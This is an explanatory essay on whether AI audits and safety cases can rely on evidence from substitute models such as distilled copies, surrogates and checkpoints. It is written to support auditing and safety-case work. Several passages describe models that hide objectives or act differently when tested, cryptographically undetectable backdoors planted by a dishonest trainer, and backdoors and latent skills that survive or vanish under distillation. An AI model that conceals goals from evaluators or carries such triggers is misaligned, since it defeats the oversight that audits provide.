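# Why audits and safety cases need claims about the neural network that is actually deployed

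## What do audits and safety cases claim, and about which model?

An AI audit is an independent check on what a developer says about its AI systems. A safety case is a written argument, usually by the developer, that a system is safe enough to use. Both contain claims about a particular AI model, for example that it has no hidden objective or that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. The model that serves users tends to be huge, secret and hard to interpret, so researchers often study an easier stand-in, such as a smaller copy, a simplified version, an older snapshot or a similar model from another company. Evidence from a stand-in may or may not support a claim about the model people use, depending on the claim and on how the two models are related.

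### Weights, activations and inspection

A large language model is a neural network, a calculation that takes a text and predicts the text that comes next. It runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes a new list to the next layer. The multipliers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the activations for any input.

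Inspecting a network means studying these numbers as well as its outputs. The numbers come without labels, so they are hard to understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe it as explaining a model's behaviour through its internal computations and not through inputs and outputs alone. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Another is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and watch whether the answer changes. The work is slow partly because of superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to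 several unrelated things. This difficulty is much of the reason a more readable substitute is appealing.

### Audits and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation by a qualified party, who gathers evidence and then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Part of the work is verification, which means confirming one specific claim. What an auditor can check depends on their access to the model. Black-box access lets them send the model questions and read its answers, while white-box access also lets them inspect its weights and activations. Most outside assessors have had only black-box access, so they have a second reason, besides readability, to use a stand-in whose weights they can get. Closer arrangements are beginning, such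 as the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), in which four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment.

An alignment audit is narrower. Marks and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, and *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes it as a search for hidden, misaligned objectives in a model that seems to behave well. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 of them, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalty or deferring to the user. None reveals its behaviour when asked directly.

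The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a specified use in a specified environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They insist that a safety case must include an argument, and criticize one AI framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without reasoning to connect the two.

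A small example shows the parts. It follows the pattern that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument.

- Claim: this model cannot give a novice useful help in making a biological weapon.
- Argument: a team of specialists has listed the ways in which a novice might use the model, and has devised test tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry any of those plans through. The model fails the tasks even after extra training on them (fine-tuning). Such training reliably brings out whatever ability is there. The model will not gain the ability while in service, and the specialists are about as inventive as real attackers.
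- Evidence: the task scores, the records of the fine-tuning runs, the specialists' reports.

A low score supports very little without every sentence of the argument, and a sceptic can see which sentences to challenge. Clymer and colleagues expect the last sentence to be hard to defend, since a team of testers is unlikely to think of every strategy. The argument also assumes that the model that failed the tasks is the model the claim is about, which is so obvious that it usually goes unwritten.

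Few AI developers would say that they have a complete safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as an "aspirational north star". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, because what companies say about losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view outside investigators should spend their effort on producing evidence. That seems right as a description of current practice, and it is a reason to be exact about what a claim would have to contain. (What published safety cases and legal rules accept as evidence is a separate matter.)

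### Presence, rate and absence

A claim in an audit or safety case may be that a model has some capability or behaviour, that the behaviour occurs at some rate, or that the model lacks the capability or behaviour. These three kinds of claim need very different evidence.

One good demonstration is enough to support a presence claim, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such results lower bounds on capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) makes the presence claim that the company's model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

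Claims about how often a model gives harmful answers rest on a sample of prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts all get harmless answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, that chance is just under 5%, so an auditor who sees 299 harmless answers can reject a harm rate of 1% or more with a 5% risk of error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough to test for harms this frequent. Rarer harms require more prompts. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 299 prompts all get harmless answers 97% of the time, and the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts for the same assurance. For a test of 100,000 prompts, Kaur puts the limit at a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, a test with no harmful answers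 cannot halve the odds that a model is the riskier of two candidates, where one has twice the harm rate of the other. These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users send.

An absence claim covers every input the model may receive, including inputs that nobody has thought of. Kaur expresses the difficulty as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds that the model is "capable" rather than "incapable under any method of asking". One reproduced success, from a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, multiplies the odds of "capable" by a hundred. A clean result on a rare behaviour has a ratio of about one, so it barely changes the odds, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

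*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that tests are now widely understood to give only a lower bound on a model's capability. An early case shows how far that bound can be below what the model can do. On a 2024 security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, then an OpenAI flagship, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that another team then gave the model better scaffolding, which is software that provides tools and organises the model's attempts. With the same weights, it exploited 71% on the first try and 100% over several tries.

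Dangerous capabilities, deception and hidden objectives still usually call for absence claims. The main concern with a dangerous capability is people who will search for a prompt that elicits it. One success may be enough for them, so a low average rate over ordinary prompts offers little reassurance. Deception is harder to audit, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international survey of the evidence, reports that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that suppresses a hidden objective during tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. They accept behavioural tests for showing that a capability is present and for bounding bias. To show that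 deception or hidden objectives are absent, they also want evidence from inside the network, though they do not think interpretability is mature enough to be sufficient alone.

Safety cases do not have to prove that a danger is entirely absent. Clymer and colleagues would accept one that puts the probability of catastrophe over a deployment period below some threshold, such as 0.1%. That threshold limits the chance that the system causes a catastrophe at all, not the number of harmful answers per thousand prompts. Some evidence can shift the odds a long way. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws out the flaw 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single clean run then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, and three independent clean runs multiply them by 729. But this calculation requires knowing the 90% figure, and researchers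 mostly estimate such figures on model organisms, so even a test of the deployed network relies partly on evidence from other networks.

### The deployed model and its substitutes

The deployed model is the exact set of trained weights that serves users, run at a particular numerical precision and in particular software. The definition includes precision because companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes the calculation. The deployed system consists of the model, its system prompt (standing instructions that the company supplies with every conversation), its tools, and the filters and monitors around it.

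A claim can be true of the model but false of the system built around it, or vice versa. If a filter blocks every recipe for a nerve agent, users cannot get the recipe from the system, although the model may be able to write it. Clymer and colleagues call an argument that relies on such barriers a control argument. The developer then doesn't have to claim that the model is incapable, but the safety case depends on the barriers holding. Conversely, a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once it has tools. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by examining only a part or a simplified version of it. They also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding, since a model may change between audit and release or soon afterwards.

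A substitute is any model that someone examines in place of the deployed one. The main kinds are these:

- A distilled copy, or student, is a network that learns to imitate the outputs of another network, its teacher.
- A replacement model is a version of a network in which researchers have swapped some parts for trained approximations that are easier to read, so that they can trace a "replacement circuit" through it.
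- A sparse twin is a separate network with mostly zero weights, which researchers train alongside a normal one and link to it by learned maps.
- Another company's open model is a network whose weights anyone can download, useful to an auditor who cannot get the deployed weights.
- A checkpoint is a saved state of the same model at one moment of its training.

Brundage and colleagues sensibly recommend that auditors get both the production version and a "helpful-only" variant with minimal safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If the variant has its own weights, the auditor who tests it is testing a substitute, even though it is closely related to the deployed model.

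### The transfer premise

An auditor who has examined a substitute and wants to conclude something about the deployed model reasons like this:

1. The substitute has property P.
2. The substitute resembles the deployed model in respect R.
3. Therefore the deployed model has P.

The conclusion follows only if a network that resembles the deployed model in respect R also shares P with it. This assumption is the transfer premise, and it depends on whether resemblance in R preserves P. For example, a photocopy of a banknote reproduces what is printed on the note's face, including the serial number, but even a sharper copy would not show whether the note has a watermark.

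Medicine has a version of the same problem. Researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome they care about, such as death from a stroke. Kaur points out that a surrogate supports claims about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Researchers have to measure both to find out whether it does.

With neural networks, R may be only an agreement in outputs, or it may extend to the computation. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely a substitute, or an explanation, matches the original's computation and not only its outputs. How much faithfulness an auditor needs depends on the claim. For a presence claim, an auditor who finds a prompt that unlocks dangerous behaviour in a substitute can try it on the deployed model, and if it works there, the transfer premise is no longer needed. An absence claim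 can't be confirmed by trying one prompt. Suppose a distilled copy gives the same answers as its teacher on 10,000 ordinary prompts. If P is a score on an exam made up of those prompts, the copy's score is the teacher's score. If P is the absence of a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, the agreement gives little reason to think P transfers from the copy to the teacher, because the trigger may be in none of the 10,000 prompts.

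## If two models give the same answers, are they equally safe?

Two models that give the same answer to every tested prompt may compute those answers differently, and so may disagree on other prompts. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and a pupil who knows how to multiply will get the same marks on a test that stays within the table, but only the second can work out 13 × 17. How a model produces its answers therefore matters even to someone who cares only about its behaviour, because that process determines what the model will do on untested prompts.

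An auditor who studies the weights of a substitute model needs a reason to think that the deployed model works the same way inside. If the only reason is that the two models give the same answers, the auditor's conclusion about the deployed model still rests on behavioural evidence, however carefully they inspected the substitute's weights.

### What behavioural evidence can support

Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives therefore applies to substitutes too. Suppose the deployed model has a hidden objective and suppresses it whenever it detects a test, while the substitute has no such objective. Their answers match on every test prompt. An auditor who inspects the substitute will correctly find no hidden objective there, but the deployed model still has one.

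Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural evidence for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, and often for claims about narrow limits on capability where the stakes are moderate.

One objection to also asking for internal evidence is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests and statistical limits, without demanding certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas general-purpose AI has no comparable limits. Their reply seems right for a chatbot that accepts any text, but it is weaker for a model in a narrow role, where the developer can restrict the inputs. Results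 that would change Seth and Sankarapu's minds include evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without any evidence from inside the network, and trials in which probes and activation patching separate aligned from misaligned models no better than good behavioural tests do.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* proves part of this argument. It describes both the evaluator and the model by the pairs of inputs they can tell apart. If the model can distinguish every pair that the evaluator can, it can answer as though it distinguished no others, and the evaluator cannot detect any extra ability. A model cannot hide the lack of an ability in the same way, because it has to give the same answer to two inputs it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. Behavioural testing can therefore expose a missing ability, but it cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker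 model. The proof assumes that the model knows what the evaluator can distinguish and can compute the imitation, which a real model may fail to do. Still, a safety case that infers the lack of an ability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model was cooperating.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives, because it lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test) needed to do so. The evidence was the model's performance on proxy tasks. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By that standard, a low score for situational awareness is weak evidence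 if a highly aware model would have a reason to score low. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the AI model" in the claim meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards.

### A million matching answers

When two models' answers match, claims about rates carry over from one model to the other, within a margin of error that the auditor can calculate. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000,000 prompts at random from the kind that users send, and the substitute and the deployed model give equivalent answers to all of them. By the same calculation used for harm rates, the auditor can be 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than about 3 in a million such prompts, because at that rate (ln 20 / 1,000,000) the chance of seeing no disagreement would be only 5%.

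If an event does not occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the general version. A tester who samples prompts at random needs about ln(1/η)/ε of them to have at least a 1 − η chance of catching an event of probability ε.

If the deployed model gives a harmful answer, then either the substitute gave one too or the two models disagreed. It follows that:

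harm rate of the deployed model ≤ harm rate of the substitute + *d*

If the substitute answers harmfully on 10 in a million of these prompts, the deployed model does so on at most about 13 in a million. This bound is precise enough for many claims about average behaviour.

The test is much less reassuring for an absence claim. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could have 3,000 disagreements daily and still be consistent with the test. That is an upper limit, so there may be none, and most of any that occur may be harmless. But the test doesn't show which prompts would produce them or how bad the answers would be. To bring the limit down to one disagreement a day, the auditor would need three billion matching answers.

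The limit also holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested where snow is rare but used where it snows constantly. A backdoor is a more extreme case, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt. If the trigger appears in one in 10 million test prompts, a test of a million prompts will miss it 90% of the time.

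Analysing the answers more cleverly cannot make up for this. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use has an average error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*, where δ is the share of prompts in actual use that contain the trigger, *L* is the extra harm when it appears, and *m* is the number of test prompts. If δ is 1% and *L* is 1, the true risk is either zero or 1%, and the average error is at least 0.23 percentage points. Someone who ran no tests and guessed 0.5% would be wrong by 0.5 points, so the million prompts can reduce the error by at most a little more than half.

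An auditor may do better by choosing each prompt based on the previous answers. Srivastava shows that this does not help if the triggers are scattered without any pattern. In the example, a million prompts chosen this way still have at most a 10% chance of including a trigger. Real triggers often have a pattern, so a skilled tester may beat that figure. But the result will still depend on how the auditor picked the prompts, unless there is a proven limit on how much the two models can disagree on any input. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for some networks.

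### Do models that agree on answers agree on reasons?

Outside researchers who study an open model in place of a closed one usually want to both predict and explain the closed model's answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how well this works. It compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks: BoolQ, WinoGrande, ANLI and RACE. All eleven are now well behind the best models. The study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their developers do not show users the probabilities that the method requires.

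On BoolQ, a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers calculated the model's log-odds:

ℓ(*x*) = log P(true) − log P(false)

A positive number means that the model favours "true", and a larger number means more confidence. The researchers then removed one sentence *i* at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which they call the attribution of that sentence:

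Δℓ(*x*, *i*) = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without *i*)

Anyone with access to the probabilities can measure both quantities without the weights. For the five models they could run themselves, the researchers also recorded attention (α), a set of internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each part of the text.

The comparison between models uses *r*², the square of the correlation coefficient. For two lists *x* and *y*, *r*² = cov(*x*, *y*)² / (var(*x*) · var(*y*)). It is the fraction of the variation in one list that a straight-line function of the other accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An *r*² of 0.718 between two models' log-odds therefore does not mean that they gave the same answer 72% of the time. Adding a constant to one list does not change *r*². If one model's log-odds were 5 lower than the other's on every question, *r*² would be 1, even though the two models would give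 opposite answers to some questions.

With *S* for the surrogate (the substitute) and *T* for the target (the model of interest), the main levels of fidelity are as follows.

| Level | What the researchers compared | Formula | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of both models | *r*²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effect of removing each sentence, in both models | *r*²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | 0.451 |
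| Mechanistic | Average attention to each sentence, in both models | *r*²(α_S, α_T) | 0.904 (open models only) |
| Cross-level | Attention in the surrogate, effect of removal in the target | *r*²(α_S, Δℓ_T) | 0.001 (open surrogate, closed target) |

In all 55 pairs, the models agreed more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. For pairs in which an open model stood in for a closed one, median agreement was 0.669 on the answers and 0.404 on which sentences mattered. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, median agreement on which words mattered was only 0.168 across all pairs.

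Random variation between runs explains little of this disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and found that if noise were the only source of disagreement, *r*² would be at least 0.913 for any pair. They also estimated that *r*² would be 0.175 if the content of the sentences made no difference, using only each sentence's role in the prompt and the answers the models gave. The observed agreement of 0.451 is well above that baseline but far below what noise alone would allow.

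The attention results give reason to be cautious about internal evidence from a substitute model. Open models attend to the text in very similar ways, but their attention barely predicts how a closed model's answer will change when a sentence is removed. Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, but removing a sentence can push the answer in either direction. Even for the size of the effect alone, average attention explained only about 20% of the variation.

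When two models both answered correctly, they agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be, which is an exception to the pattern that models agree on answers more than on reasons. Competent models tend to give high log-odds to questions whose correct answer is "true" and low log-odds to the others, so a straight line fits the two clusters well even if the models' confidence does not match within either one. Chlenski and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, and analysed the "true" and "false" ones separately. Agreement on log-odds fell to 0.214 for the "true" questions and 0.197 for the "false" ones, while agreement on attributions was 0.559 and 0.508.

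Prediction agreement is still a good way to choose a substitute, since the pairs that did well on it nearly always did well on attribution too. But a substitute can explain some answers much better than others. In one case, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B stood in for OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, it found the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method that counts words shared with the question. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time.

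A substitute model gives auditors the least information about errors it does not share. When one of the closed models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in Qwen's best third of questions. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66–80% of the time.

These experiments concern reading comprehension and do not test whether findings about deception transfer. Removing a sentence shows what an answer depends on, but not how the network computes it. Each shortened passage is also a new prompt, and two models with identical log-odds on the full and shortened prompts would have identical attributions. So if two models give the same answer for different reasons, they will respond differently to some other prompt.

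### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that it is not always feasible to tell a safe model from an unsafe one by testing them with prompts, however many or well chosen. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application and get whichever decision it wants.

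Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from the original by queries alone. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.) Without the trainer's secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help anyone without the key construct new ones.

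Suppose the bank's auditor examines the original classifier instead of the backdoored one. The two agree on every input that a feasible test could include, but the firm can control the decisions of only the backdoored one. Matching models are therefore not necessarily equally safe, at least for classifiers and given the cryptographic assumption.

This theorem is about what queries can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights, so an inspector might notice that it exists, even though finding a working trigger would still be infeasible. That is a good reason to inspect the deployed network itself.

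The paper's second theorem shows that inspection has limits too. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random and kept fixed, so that training sets only the final weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network just by tampering with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. Large language models are not networks of this kind, because their training adjusts all the layers. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The result does rule out a general guarantee that anyone with the weights can find every backdoor.

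Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a more encouraging result for a common kind of attack, in which the attacker can install the backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Training a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples is itself a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the process and recover the rule. In one of Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was too hard to learn. This is limited help to an auditor who does not know whether there is a backdoor, because neither the weights nor a substitute model without the backdoor can supply labelled examples of the trigger.

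Goldwasser and colleagues also show that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same output for every possible input but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change at all. The inability argument for a biological weapons claim relied on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the converted network would have no effect, whereas the original might quickly learn the dangerous task. Nobody is likely to build such a substitute by accident, but the example shows that identical answers on every input are not enough to support a claim about what a model could do after more training.

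### Is it enough to fit every observation?

Some philosophers would say that all this asks too much of a substitute. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose treating a readable surrogate as a theory of a black-box model, in the sense of constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed in 1980. On this view, a good scientific theory has to agree with what people can observe, and scientists need not believe what it implies about things they cannot observe. Their surrogate must match the model on all available observations, but "needs not give guarantees for unobserved black-box behaviour".

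This standard is stricter than usual in one respect, because researchers normally tolerate some errors in a surrogate. The surrogate's maintainers must also commit to revising it whenever a new observation does not fit, and document how they do so. This is sensible for many purposes. For example, a company that wants to explain past decisions to customers can use a surrogate that reproduces every one of them, and outsiders can check the record.

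Müller and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts the age group of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from seven measurements. Their surrogate was a set of simple rules that an algorithm built by processing 4,177 observations one at a time. The final surrogate had only 20 rules and matched the network on every observation, but the algorithm had to update it 187 times to get there. Before each update, the surrogate had matched the network on all earlier observations, then either gave the wrong answer for the next one or had no rule for it.

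In the abalone example, waiting for a mistake before updating the surrogate does little harm. For an absence claim, the first observation that does not fit may be the disaster the audit was supposed to prevent. If a model has a backdoor, a surrogate without one could match it on every prompt, and so satisfy the standard, until someone used the trigger. Müller and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they present the method as a complement to other tools. They also assume that the model stays fixed, so a new version would require a new surrogate.

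Constructive empiricism does not solve the problem either. Even if we set aside questions about a model's "true reasoning" as unanswerable and consider only what people can observe, a safety case must still include claims about how the model will reply to untried prompts. Those replies are observable, even though nobody has observed them yet.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can fit the same answers while following different internal logic. They propose collecting more kinds of observation, such as which inputs influenced each answer, so that fewer surrogates fit. The results from BoolQ suggest that this would exclude many surrogates that look good on answers alone. For an auditor who has the deployed weights, the activations are observations too, so by the framework's own standard a surrogate would have to account for any activations in the record as well as the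 outputs.

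## What does a distilled copy inherit from the original?

A distilled copy is often smaller than its teacher and so easier to study. Developers routinely make such copies because a small model that behaves like a large one is cheaper to run. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) gives as recent examples the smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its R1 model, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. An auditor could examine a copy in place of the deployed model if the copy inherited the properties that matter for safety. In experiments, copies have inherited some of these properties and lost others, and some have had flaws that their teachers lacked.

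### Training a student

Distillation usually goes like this:

1. Collect a large set of prompts, often from a public dataset.
2. Run the teacher on them and record, at each position in the text, the probability it gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Run the student on the same text and measure how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce that distance, and repeat.

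The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), then

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_*v* *p*(*v*) log( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training minimises its average over all positions in the data.

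Developers often soften the probabilities first. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) gives the standard formula, *p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_*j* exp(*z_j*/*T*), where *z_i* is the network's raw score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more from the teacher's scores for unlikely tokens. In a simpler variant, the student trains only on text the teacher generated, not on the probabilities.

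These formulas do not include the teacher's weights or activations, so training does not directly constrain how the student computes its answers or what it does on other text.

### Circuits that disappear or move

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out a particular task. Some of the best-studied circuits are in GPT-2, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for two of GPT-2's circuits in its well-known six-layer student, DistilGPT-2.

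The first circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down to lunch, and Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Anna". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other 94.8% of the time, and DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2 systematically favored the wrong one. The components that choose the name are in GPT-2's later layers, and no component of DistilGPT-2 performed the same function.

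The second circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student did nearly as well on this task as its teacher, GPT-2, with 87.3% accuracy against 94.0%. But a component in the student's layer 4 played the same role as one in GPT-2's layer 9, and the two had very similar attention patterns (an average correlation of 0.945).

A behavioural test would expose the first difference if someone thought to run it. The second is a problem for interpretability, because anyone who used a correct map of the student to study the teacher would look in the wrong place. Haskins and Adams found related changes in larger pairs of models, including Llama-3.1-8B and a student half its size. The students relied more heavily on fewer components and dropped some of the less important ones.

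*Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes a way to train a student to copy the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs, but notes that someone must first identify those circuits in the teacher. An auditor would therefore have to inspect the teacher before using this method.

### Latent capabilities

A latent capability is one that a model does not show in ordinary use but regains with a little prompting or training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether students inherit latent capabilities.

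Their first experiment used a network with 100 million parameters that had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A second network of the same design, the "oracle", had trained only on the English. The researchers then trained the bilingual network to match the oracle's output probabilities on English and Korean text, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They trained a third network, starting from random weights, to match the oracle in the same way. All three now gave nearly the same outputs, even on Korean.

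The researchers then ran a relearning test, training each network for 500 more steps on Korean text, about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and recorded the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The network that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle did, while the network that had started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's pace.

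The same thing happened with arithmetic in networks of 300 million parameters. The original had learned all four operations, while the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. After matching, the original recovered multiplication and division far sooner than the other two networks. Near-perfect agreement with a model that never had a skill is therefore weak evidence that the skill is gone.

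In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues took the networks that had learned Korean or multiplication and suppressed those skills with three standard "unlearning" methods. GradDiff raises a model's error on the unwanted material while keeping it low elsewhere, MaxEnt pushes its answers on that material towards uniform guessing, and RMU pushes its internal activations in a random direction. They then used each suppressed network as the teacher for a new network of the same design with random starting weights. The students behaved like their teachers, but in the relearning test they recovered the missing skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never learned it.

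The exception was RMU in arithmetic, where distillation helped less, though the student still resisted relearning better than its teacher. RMU had also suppressed the unwanted operations less well, leaving the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on them and 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt.

Lee and colleagues also tried an intermediate procedure that starts the student from the suppressed network's weights mixed with random noise. The more they altered the weights before distillation, the more slowly the student relearned the skill. This suggests that the latent skill is in the weights, and that a student loses more of it when its starting weights differ more from the suppressed network's. These networks are small, and half of the original's language data was Korean, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large models. The procedure also slowed relearning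 on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by about 5%.

Now suppose that a developer has suppressed a dangerous skill in its deployed model. An auditor distils the model into a fresh student, fine-tunes the student and finds that the skill does not come back. The student would probably pass this test if the teacher had never had the skill, and it would probably also pass if the teacher still had it in latent form. The likelihood ratio is close to one, so a clean student is no evidence of a clean teacher. Fine-tuning the deployed model itself is more informative, because suppressed skills tend to return quickly, as a survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports. (Whether the developer should deploy the student instead is a separate question.)

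### Backdoors

Backdoors often disappear in distillation too. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models, each with a known backdoor that made it more likely to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions, and tried 300 harmful requests on teachers and students. With the trigger, the teachers complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of the requests, and no student complied with more than 5.7%. Three of the six students complied no more often with the trigger than without it.

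The likely reason is that the triggers almost never occurred in the Alpaca instructions, so the training text gave the student little or no sign of them. An auditor who did not know the trigger would also be unlikely to include it in the prompts used for distillation. But distillation does not reliably remove backdoors either, because some do transfer through clean data, as De Muri and colleagues also showed.

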